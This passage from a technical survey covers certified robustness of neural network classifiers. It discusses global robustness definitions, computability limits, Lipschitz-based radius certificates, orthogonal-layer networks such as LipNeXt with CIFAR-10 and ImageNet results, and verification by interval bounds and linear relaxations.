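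Other definitions of global robustness replace ⊥ with the network's confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1 computed from the scores. The original such definition requires every confident prediction to be locally robust. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) found this too strict, since even networks that seem secure can fail it. The paper requires only that two nearby predictions agree if both are confident, so low confidence has the same role as ⊥ in the definition by Leino and colleagues. Proving either property for an existing network is hard. The paper reports that the best earlier method could handle 15 ReLUs, while its own method handles layers of 500 ReLUs and inputs with up to 561 dimensions.

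### Several labels at the boundary

A classifier could return a set of labels instead of refusing to answer. Zhou and colleagues start from the map that takes a set of inputs to the set of labels the classifier assigns to those inputs. If the output for a ball around x is a single label, the ball's radius is a valid certificate. They call such a map robust if it is continuous in a sense suited to sets. For single inputs, this means that the output at every input close enough to x contains only labels from the output at x.

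In their example, a classifier labels inputs from −1 to 0 as c₁ and inputs above 0, up to 1, as c₂. It isn't robust at 0, because its output there is {c₁} but its output just above 0 is {c₂}. Changing the output at 0 to {c₁, c₂} makes the classifier robust there, since the outputs at nearby inputs, {c₁} and {c₂}, are both contained in {c₁, c₂}.

Zhou and colleagues prove that every classifier on a box has a tightest robust approximation of this kind, one that adds as few labels as possible. They also prove that any robust approximation of a non-constant classifier must return more than one label for at least one input. If it returned only one label for each input, it would be an ordinary continuous classifier and therefore constant.

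The tightest approximation needs several labels only on the decision boundary, which usually has volume 0. In the two-input network, it would return {A, B} on the two edges of the wedge and {B} at (−1, 0), where the GloRo network abstains. Returning sets of labels thus restores continuity while still giving a single label almost everywhere, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum radius. In the one-dimensional example, the output at 0.001 is {c₂}, and the radius there is 0.001. To guarantee a radius of at least r wherever there is a single label, the classifier would have to return several labels throughout a strip around the boundary, much as a GloRo network abstains throughout a strip. Practical approximations have such strips anyway, because nobody knows in general whether a program can compute the tightest approximation.

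### What a program can compute

The connectedness theorem also limits which label functions a program can compute on real inputs. In the standard model of computation with real numbers, a program reads better and better approximations of its input and must give a label after finitely many of them. Every other input that fits those approximations gets the same label, so a computable label function has a positive radius at every input and is therefore continuous.

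*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no program can compute a non-constant classifier on a connected domain, such as a cube of real-valued inputs. If the domain has gaps, a program may exist. In the paper's example, one class lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3, so a program can classify every input by comparing it with 1.5.

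They also state that no program can compute a classifier if the distance between two of its classes is 0, which is too strong as a general rule. Let the domain be all real numbers except 0, with the sign of x as the label. A program can read approximations of x until the remaining error is smaller than the distance to 0, which always happens eventually. The two classes are at distance 0, yet the label function is continuous on its whole domain, with radius |x| at x. Computability needs a positive radius at each input, but not the single radius for all inputs that a positive distance between the classes gives. The difference disappears on a closed and bounded domain, because two classes at distance 0 then have a common limit point in the domain, where the label function jumps.

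Boche and colleagues point out that an extra class for unknown inputs doesn't help on a connected domain. If a GloRo network's top score yⱼ equals y⊥, the score of ⊥, a program with exact real inputs may never determine whether one is higher. The program can always finish if it is allowed to return either output when the scores are nearly equal. It answers j once it has confirmed that yⱼ is above y⊥, and abstains once it has confirmed that yⱼ is less than, say, 0.001 above y⊥. At least one of these checks always finishes, and every answer is still certified. However, the output is no longer a function of the input, because it can depend on which approximations of the input the program reads.

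Boche and colleagues also report that no algorithm can recognise all the errors of a program that approximates a non-computable classifier. One-sided warnings are possible in some cases. For example, Boche and colleagues approximate the sign of x by a smooth function and compute how far x must be from 0 for the approximation to be good. Sound but incomplete certificates work in a similar way. These computability limits apply to real-valued inputs, and Boche and colleagues show that they don't arise if the inputs come from a discrete grid.

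### Data whose classes lie apart

A box of images includes random noise and every blend of a dog image with a cat image. A classifier will rarely receive most of these, and there may be gaps between the classes among the images it does receive. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between examples of different classes in four image datasets with pixel values from 0 to 1.

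| Dataset | Usual perturbation size | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual perturbation size. The figures exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

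For r-separated data, Yang and colleagues construct a classifier that is correct and has radius r at every data point. The score of each class is the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. At a data point, the correct class has score 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class's score stays below 1 and the other scores stay above 1.

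This classifier still has a decision boundary, which runs through the gaps. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the radius r applies only at the data points, which don't form a connected set. The construction also assumes that every member of each class is known. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, which can't prove that the underlying classes are separated. Close pairs must be rare, though, if none appear in the test sets.

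In *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) object that continuous classifiers that work well in separate regions can't always be joined into one continuous classifier for the whole domain. They say the problem arises in domains with holes, and that their theorem doesn't rule out continuous scores in general. The objection doesn't affect the construction by Yang and colleagues, which doesn't join classifiers from separate regions. It uses the distance to a class, a single continuous function on the whole input space that has the required properties whenever the data are separated.

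Network size is a more serious problem. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that for some data, even with well-separated classes and a flat boundary between them, a ReLU network needs a size exponential in the input dimension to achieve a low robust error on new inputs. Fitting the training examples robustly takes a far smaller network. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) finds that, up to the precision of its bounds, this needs no more parameters than ordinary fitting when the radius is small compared with the distance between the classes. The number of parameters needed grows as the radius increases relative to that distance.

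The amount of training data also matters. For classes that a flat boundary separates with radius exactly r, *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier can grow in proportion to the input dimension. With some extra separation beyond r, this number no longer depends on the dimension. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods did much better on training images than on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise. When classes are separated, a robust classifier exists, but a network of practical size may be unable to represent it, and training may not find it.

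### Most inputs instead of every input

Certified accuracy replaces the requirement "for every input" with a share of inputs. Brau and colleagues define the underlying quantity as the probability that a random input is correctly classified and robust at a given radius. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates a lower bound on this probability, because a method may fail to certify inputs that are robust.

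The number of test inputs determines how precise the estimate is. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which halving the error takes about four times as many samples. For 10,000 independent test images, the inequality puts the measured share within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. This margin doesn't depend on the input dimension, but it holds only for inputs from the same source as the test set. Most possible images are meaningless, so Li and colleagues draw inputs from a program that generates realistic examples instead of sampling uniformly from all images.

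An average also doesn't identify the inputs that fail. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, link the radius to the network's confidence, so that a user can look up a likely radius for a new input. Their guarantee has this form:

> Among inputs with confidence at least κ, the share with a radius below r is less than α/q.

Here q is a lower bound on the share of all inputs that reach confidence κ, and α is a small number chosen in advance. To obtain the guarantee, they draw s random inputs and measure the confidence and radius of each. They then set r to the smallest radius among those with confidence at least κ.

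The sample must be large enough that it almost certainly includes a counterexample if counterexamples make up a share α or more of all inputs. With a chance of at most β that the sample fails in this respect, it is enough that

s ≥ 2/(α · ln 2) · (ln(1/β) + 2 · ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sα/8))).

Since s appears on both sides, Blohm and colleagues solve for it numerically. The factor 2 in front of ln(2s) is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated the possible sets of counterexamples are. Each set consists of the inputs with radius below r and confidence at least κ, which fill a corner of a plot of radius against confidence. The factor is therefore 2 for every network, and s doesn't depend on the input dimension or the number of classes.

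For α = 0.0001 and β = 0.005, the formula gives 989,534 samples. With q = 0.01, at most 1% of sufficiently confident inputs then have a radius below the stated radius. For α = 0.0025, the formula gives 31,635 samples, and with q = 0.05 the limit is 5%. Both guarantees hold with 99% probability, simultaneously for all values of κ that the sample covers.

Blohm and colleagues tested this in 230 runs on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in 211 runs the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. In 80 runs, all on MNIST, a verification tool computed proven lower bounds on the radius, and 78 of these runs were consistent. In the other 150, which include all the runs on CIFAR-10 and on the largest network (about 9.5 million parameters), an attack searched for the nearest adversarial example, and 133 were consistent. An attack can miss closer examples, so its radii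 are only upper bounds, and the guarantee in those runs covers only what this attack can find.

Some of the failures may come from the sampling. Blohm and colleagues didn't have a million fresh images, so they added random noise to held-out ones. They prove that if the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the sampled and the real distribution, the limit α/q becomes (α + Λ)/(q − Λ). With α = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, a difference of Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. At Λ = 0.005 the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The distribution of noisy copies of some 10,000 images could easily differ from the real distribution by that much.

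An attacker's inputs don't come from the sampled distribution, so a looked-up radius doesn't apply to them and each needs its own certificate.

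## Turning a bound on the rate of change into a radius

Certifying each input separately is practical only if each certificate takes little computation. The certificates that require the least come from a bound on how fast a network's scores can change. Once someone has proved such a bound, certifying an input takes one run of the network to get its scores and a calculation of the radius from them.

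### How a modulus of continuity gives δ a value

In the proof by Huang and colleagues that a strict winner has a positive radius, continuity supplies a distance δᵢ of unknown size within which gᵢ, the top score minus the score of class i, stays above 0. A modulus of continuity for gᵢ fills in the size. Let ω be an increasing function with

|gᵢ(x + h) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ ω(‖h‖) for all x and h.

The gap gᵢ stays above 0 as long as ω(‖h‖) < gᵢ(x). So δᵢ can be any t such that ω(s) < gᵢ(x) whenever 0 ≤ s < t. The smallest δᵢ over all the other classes is a certified radius.

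For example, suppose the inputs are the nonnegative numbers, and the label is A if the score 0.5 − √x is positive and B otherwise. The score has the modulus √t. At x = 0 the score is 0.5, and √t is below 0.5 for every t below 0.25, so 0.25 is a certified radius. It is also the exact robustness radius, because the score at 0.25 is 0 and the label there is B. The score has no Lipschitz constant, but its modulus is enough to certify a radius.

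If gᵢ has Lipschitz constant L, then ω(t) = L · t is a modulus, and the radius is gᵢ(x)/L. A better modulus can give a larger radius. For example, the score 3 + sin(1000x) has Lipschitz constant 1000, which gives a radius of 0.003 at x = 0. But the score never changes by more than 2, so the smaller of 1000t and 2 is also a modulus. This modulus never reaches 3, the score at x = 0, so every radius is valid. Researchers still mostly use Lipschitz constants, because one number per layer is enough to bound a whole network.

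### The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

Suppose the whole list of scores y has Lipschitz constant L, so that

‖y(x + h) − y(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖h‖,

with the same norm on both sides. Let a be the amount by which the top score falls under the perturbation h, and b the amount by which some other score rises. The gap between the two shrinks by a + b. In the ℓ2 norm, a² + b² is at most (L · ‖h‖)², and

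(a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²),

so the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖h‖. In the worst case, the two scores move toward each other by equal amounts. In the ℓ∞ norm, a and b can both be as large as L · ‖h‖, and the gap can shrink by 2 · L · ‖h‖. The label can't change while the possible shrinkage is smaller than the margin.

The same argument works for any ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the absolute changes. Brau and colleagues give the general certificate:

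> r = margin / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For ℓ2, q is 2 and the factor is √2. For ℓ∞, p is ∞, so q is 1 and the factor is 2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives a short proof. The gap between scores j and i is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in place j, −1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. The second vector has ℓq norm 2^(1/q), and by Hölder's inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the ℓp norm of one times the ℓq norm of the other.

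Brau and colleagues allow perturbations of size up to and including r, while Luo and colleagues require ‖h‖ < r. Only the strict inequality guarantees that the label stays the same. In the two-input network, the scores ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2) together have ℓ2 constant √2, so the certified radius at (1, 1) is 2/(√2 · √2) = 1. The point (1, 0) is exactly that distance away and has the other label.

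The extra factor disappears if L bounds a score difference instead of the whole list of scores. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide each gap gᵢ(x) by a Lipschitz constant for gᵢ and take the smallest result. The two-input network has only one difference, its score s. Each of the four formulas for s changes by at most twice the size of the perturbation, in either norm, and s is continuous across the regions, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. At (1, 1), where s is 2, the radius is 2/2 = 1.

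Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a bound for the whole network without using the four formulas. If one layer multiplies distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 5, both together multiply them by at most 15. The ℓ2 constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. The ℓ∞ constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in a row. ReLU has constant 1 in both norms. The first layer of the two-input network has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the last layer has the single row (1, −1).

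| Method at (1, 1) | ℓ2 calculation | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ calculation | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True constant of s | 2/2 | 1 | 2/2 | 1 |
| Constant of both scores, with the factor | 2/(√2 · √2) | 1 | 2/(2 · 2) | 0.5 |
| Product of layer constants for s | 2/(√2 · √2) | 1 | 2/(2 · 2) | 0.5 |

### Why products of layer constants are loose

The ℓ∞ product is twice the true constant because no single perturbation is the worst case for both layers. If h1 and h2 are both t, the first layer's output x1 + x2 rises by 2t but x1 − x2 stays the same. If h2 is −t instead, x1 − x2 rises by 2t and x1 + x2 stays the same. The last layer would double the 2t change only if one output rose by 2t while the other fell by 2t. But the outputs change by h1 + h2 and h1 − h2, and these changes differ by 2 · h2, which is at most 2t in size.

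In deeper networks the same mismatch occurs at every boundary between layers, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Luo and colleagues describe a result by Virmaux and Scaman for the case in which these directions are random and unrelated. If each layer's matrix also stretches one direction far more than all the others, the product is too large by a factor of about π at every boundary. Ten layers have nine boundaries, so their product is too large by a factor of about 30,000. The directions in trained networks aren't independent, so this only indicates how quickly the error can grow.

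The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, is another example. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but each of its two weight layers has ℓ2 constant √2, so the product is 2. Whenever one ReLU output rises, the other falls or stays at 0, but the network's output could change at a rate of 2 only if both rose together, each by the full change in x. At x = 1 the product gives a certified radius of 0.5, half the true radius.

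Even the exact global constant can give too small a radius, because it has to hold for all inputs and a certificate concerns only one ball. Weng and colleagues show that a constant L valid within distance R of x gives the radius gᵢ(x)/L or R, whichever is smaller. At (−1, 3) in the two-input network, s is 2 and the global constant gives an ℓ2 radius of 1. Within distance √2 of that point, s equals x1 + x2, which has the smaller constant √2. The local radius is therefore √2, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

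Luo and colleagues report that computing the true constant is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. Some programs compute exact constants for small ReLU networks, and others use a moderate amount of computation to prove bounds tighter than the product.

### Estimated constants and proven constants

Overestimating L gives a radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid. Luo and colleagues, for instance, lower two published constants, from 1 to 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that some networks use in place of ReLU, and from 1 to 1/2 for the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. With five layers of sigmoids, the old value makes the product 1,024 times too large. Underestimating L, however, can give a radius larger than the robustness radius, which makes the certificate false.

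Power iteration, the standard way to find the largest singular value, repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a vector, which turns the vector toward the direction of greatest stretch. Each estimate is the stretch of one actual vector, so it can't be above the true maximum and is usually below it, which makes the radius too large. For example, if a matrix stretches two perpendicular directions by factors of 2 and 1.8, a starting vector halfway between them gives an estimate of 1.90, and using that instead of 2 makes the radius about 5% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the value from above, although rounding errors can affect those too.

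The CLEVER score, from Weng and colleagues, was an early attempt to handle large image networks by estimating L from samples. Around each image, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5, computed the slope of a score difference at every point, and kept the steepest slope in each batch. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the maximum of many samples, to these slopes and used its finite upper end as their estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

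The CLEVER score was a large improvement on an older method that used the slopes between pairs of sampled points. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, with random target classes, an attack found adversarial examples at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.372. The older method gave an average radius of 2.497, which is far too large, and CLEVER gave 0.146. A certified radius can't contain an adversarial example for any image, and the averages don't show whether every score meets that requirement. For Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, the attack found an adversarial example closer than the CLEVER score on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on how the target class was chosen. For two other ImageNet networks, the figure was at most 4%.

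The fitted distribution matched the sampled maxima well for nearly every image, but this is no evidence about slopes where no samples fell. If the classifier's scores are steep only in a region that fills one millionth of the ball, there is about a 60% chance that all 512,000 points miss it. An attacker who follows the slope of the scores can find such a region without relying on chance. Weng and colleagues presented their score as an estimate of a lower bound, when methods that gave proofs could handle only very small networks. Researchers have since obtained proven constants for ImageNet networks by building the networks differently.

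### A layer with Lipschitz constant 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The bound is fairly tight if the layers preserve most distances instead of shrinking them. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors, preserve all ℓ2 distances. A suitable nonlinear function has to follow each matrix, because a chain of matrices is equivalent to a single matrix.

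ReLU is a poor choice here because it turns every negative number into 0, which erases the differences between them. In the network for |x|, scaling each of the two weight layers down to constant 1 means dividing both by √2, so the network outputs |x|/2. Its slope is then half of what the limit allows, and no later layer may stretch the values back. Using the absolute value as the activation avoids this, since | |a| − |b| | is at most |a − b| and the slope is always 1 or −1. Sorting the numbers in small groups, as the GroupSort activation does, also works because it only rearranges them. Brau and colleagues report that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. ReLU networks can too if each layer adds its result to its own input in a way that keeps the constant at 1.

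In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network from layers that are simple enough to follow completely. The data going through a layer form a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. The layer does the following:

1. It adds a learned number to every position, the same for all channels. Adding the same thing to two inputs doesn't change the distance between them.
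2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It moves one sixteenth of the channels up by one position, and other sixteenths down, left and right. Values that leave the grid on one side come back on the opposite side, so the step only rearranges numbers.
4. It multiplies by the transpose of R, which undoes the rotation, then by another orthogonal matrix M, and adds a learned constant to each channel.
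5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

Only the absolute values can change the distance between two inputs, and they can only reduce it. For example, with two channels, let the matrix rotate (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), and take the absolute value of the first entry. The inputs (1, 3) and (2, 2) are √2 apart, and so are their outputs, (√2, 2√2) and (0, 2√2). The inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1) are 2√2 apart but have the same output, (√2, 2√2). Rotating this output back gives (3, 1), so the layer has sorted both inputs into descending order.

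The shifts let the network combine values from different positions, since the matrices combine only the channels within a position. Without the shifts, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Most image networks combine positions with convolutions, which replace each value by a weighted sum of its neighbours. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the same wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with or without a change of sign. After the last layer, the network squares the values in each channel, sums them over all positions and takes the square root. This operation also has constant 1, and the network computes the class scores from the results.

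Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal, and an ordinary update doesn't. Brau and colleagues distinguish three remedies. A penalty in the training objective pulls the matrices toward orthogonality, but it usually leaves them only close to it. Alternatively, the program can train unrestricted numbers and compute an orthogonal matrix from them with a fixed formula, which adds work at every step. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the current matrix by a small rotation, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is again orthogonal. They compute the rotation as the exponential of a matrix A,

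I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

where I is the identity matrix and A changes sign when mirrored across its diagonal. Training steps are small in large networks, so the first few terms are enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in the plane, stopping after A²/2 stretches lengths by about one part in ten million. These errors add up over many steps, and after each pass through the training data the program resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

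### Training for large margins

A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes certificates valid but not necessarily large. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34. The ordinary network's margin is thirty times larger, but it shrinks at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance on the way to the decision boundary.

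Multiplying all the scores by 10 would multiply the margin by 10, but also L, and the radius would stay the same. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, make this point about temperature scaling, a common method for adjusting a network's confidence that divides all scores by one number. Training therefore has to increase the margin while L stays fixed. One objective for this, the hinge loss, charges each training example the amount

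max(0, √2 · L · r − M),

where r is the radius that the designer wants and M is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. With L = 1 and r = 36/255, the charge is 0 once M reaches 0.2. Another option is to subtract a fixed amount from the true class's score during training, so that the network has to win by more than that amount. Some newer objectives reduce the pressure on examples whose margin is already large enough, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

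The choice of L still matters in practice, because the usual training objective, cross-entropy, depends on the absolute size of the scores. Chiron and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with different fixed limits on L and reported clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly.

| Limit on L | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255 |
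|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |

With a Lipschitz bound of L = 128, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 25.6. Cross-entropy is already almost 0 at a margin of 10, so training does little to increase the margin beyond that. With L = 1, the network can't make confident predictions even on easy images, and its accuracy drops.

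The network with L = 128 is probably much more robust than its certificates guarantee. The certificates covered 0.8% of the test images at an ℓ2 distance of 0.14, while 32.8% were still correctly labelled after a strong set of attacks at the larger distance of 0.5. The 32.8% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy at that distance, but it is far above 0.8%. An ordinary network of similar design had 93.0% clean accuracy but only 0.3% under the same attacks. Limiting L therefore made the network harder to fool, even where the bound was too loose to prove it.

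### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues published the following results in January 2026. All radii are ℓ2 distances with pixel values from 0 to 1. The radius 36/255, about 0.14, is the size of a perturbation that changes only one colour value, by 36 of its 255 steps.

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
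| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 36/255 | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 72/255 | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, so no single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. Each was trained with an objective that covered radii up to 1.5 times the one in its row. Training for the larger of the two table radii lowered clean accuracy by 16 percentage points.

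These networks are not the best at every radius. Without generated images, LipNeXt's highest certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 was 45.9%, with a network of 64 million parameters. Two older designs reached 49.0% and 47.1%, but their clean accuracy was 71.6% and 73.3%, against 81.5% for the LipNeXt network. In July 2026, Chiron and colleagues reported newer but lower results. Their best certified accuracy at 36/255 was 63.1%, with a clean accuracy of 76.9%. They used a much smaller network and had a different aim, which was to make its stated confidence match its accuracy.

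On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, and adding generated images to the training set solved it. Adding data has diminishing returns, however. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy.

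### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

LipNeXt borrows several design ideas from transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, but does not use their central component, the attention layer. For each token in a list, such as a word or image patch represented as a list of numbers, attention computes a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so the layer's rate of change is unbounded.

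Two tokens that are single numbers, x1 and M, are enough to show it. With all learned weights set to 1, the output for the first token is

(e^(x1 · x1) · x1 + e^(x1 · M) · M) / (e^(x1 · x1) + e^(x1 · M)).

At x1 = 0 both tokens have weight 1/2, and the output is M/2. A small increase in x1 moves weight toward M at a rate proportional to M, and the resulting change in output is proportional to the weight moved times M. The slope at x1 = 0 is 1/2 + M²/4, which is 25.5 for M = 10 and 2,500.5 for M = 100, so no single L works for every M. The function is continuous everywhere, so there is still a δ for each ε, but at x1 = 0 this δ shrinks toward 0 as M grows.

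Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a layer that works directly on image patches has one. But the proven constants are large. One bound in the survey by Luo and colleagues grows with the square of the input's norm and is proportional to n(n + 1) for n tokens, a factor of 10,100 for 100 tokens. Later bounds are tighter but still grow with the number of tokens and the size of the input.

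Some researchers have changed the attention layer so that its weights depend on the squared distance between learned versions of two tokens instead of their product. This gives the layer a Lipschitz constant that doesn't depend on the size of the input, but for n tokens the proven ℓ2 constant still grows roughly like √n · log n. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, is another obstacle. It divides by the standard deviation of a token's numbers, so its slope can grow without limit as that deviation approaches 0. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz versions of attention more useful for stable training than for certificates. Gaussian smoothing avoids these problems because its Lipschitz bound depends only on the amount of noise added to the input.

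## Checking infinitely many perturbations with a finite computation

Verification methods examine the ball around one input instead of relying on a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. This often gives a larger radius but takes more computation. The ball contains uncountably many inputs, so no program can run the network on all of them.

### Why samples don't prove a certificate

Sampling can miss a small region, as it can with the CLEVER score. A classifier may give label A at a million tested points of a ball and label B somewhere between them. Testing more points shrinks the gaps, but any finite number of points leaves some.

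A deliberate search for a bad point is more effective, but a failed search isn't a proof either. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a yearly contest between programs that check properties of neural networks. The contest includes a set of 60 problems with counterexamples that the designers made hard to find for the usual attack, which follows the slope of the scores. Two strong tools found counterexamples to 45 and 39 of these problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that relies on the usual attack, found none.

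Another entrant, SobolBox, spreads sample points evenly over the input region and improves the most promising ones. If the outputs it finds stay within the required limits, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On networks with five inputs, SobolBox gave 115 such answers, and no other tool refuted any of them. On 21 properties of image generators, the organisers counted two of its answers as wrong.

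A finite proof is possible because the network has a finite description. Each layer consists of weighted sums and simple functions such as ReLU, and a short calculation can bound each of these over a range of values. The program starts with the ball and computes, layer by layer, an enclosure, which is a set that contains every value the layer can produce. If every score in the last enclosure gives label A, then every input in the ball has label A. If some scores in it give label B, the program returns "unknown", because an enclosure may contain values that the network never produces.

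### Interval bounds

The simplest enclosure gives each number in the network its own interval. If every input changes by at most r, a weighted sum changes by at most r times the sum of the absolute weights. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval.

For the two-input network at (1, 1) and any r up to 1, the steps are:

| Quantity | Value at (1, 1) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
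|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2 | 2 − 2r | 2 + 2r |
| x1 − x2 | 0 | −2r | 2r |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 2 | 2 − 2r | 2 + 2r |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 | 0 | 2r |
| Score s | 2 | 2 − 4r | 2 + 2r |

The lower bound on s is the smallest value of the first ReLU minus the largest value of the second. The label is A as long as 2 − 4r is positive, which certifies every r below 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm.

The true radius is 1, because the score never falls below 2 − 2r in this square. The first ReLU reaches its minimum only if x1 = 1 − r, and the second reaches its maximum only if x1 = 1 + r. One input can't have both values, but separate intervals don't record that the two ReLUs depend on the same x1.

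The product of layer constants also gave 0.5 at this point. Intervals can certify a larger radius at other points, because they depend on the location of the ball. At (−1, 3), where the product again certifies only 0.5, the difference x1 − x2 is −4, so the second ReLU stays at 0 for every r up to 2. The lower bound on the score is then 2 − 2r, which certifies every r below 1, the exact ℓ∞ radius.

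Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, so it takes little more computation than an ordinary run. It ignores how these values depend on one another, and in deep networks the resulting error accumulates and the intervals become very wide. Including the bounds in the training objective can counter this and make the network easier to verify.

### Linear relaxations and case splits

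A linear relaxation tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. It replaces a ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it throughout the interval.

In the example, z = x1 − x2 lies between −2r and 2r. On that interval, ReLU(z) is never above the line that joins its two end values:

ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + r.

For r up to 1, the first ReLU equals x1 + x2 everywhere in the square and needs no approximation. Therefore

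s ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)/2 − r = x1/2 + 3 · x2/2 − r.

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 1 − r, where it equals 2 − 3r. This certifies every r below 2/3. Using the same x1 in both places removes part of the loss.

If a ReLU has a positive effect on the score, the proof needs a line below it instead. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and programs search for the α values that give the best final bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines such bounds with case splits.

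Enclosures can also have more flexible shapes than boxes. Zhou and colleagues list boxes, zonotopes and polytopes in order of increasing accuracy and computation. A zonotope is a polytope that is symmetric about its centre, and it can represent two quantities that rise and fall together. Accuracy also depends on how a method handles each ReLU. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) gives a small network for which one version of the zonotope method fails because its enclosure contains a point with two equal scores, although the correct score is always higher by at least 0.1. Using two zonotopes, one for each case of a ReLU, proves the property, as does the straight-line bound above.

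Splitting cases removes the approximation entirely. The second ReLU in the two-input network is 0 if x1 ≤ x2 and equals x1 − x2 otherwise:

- If x1 ≤ x2, then s = x1 + x2, which is at least 2 − 2r.
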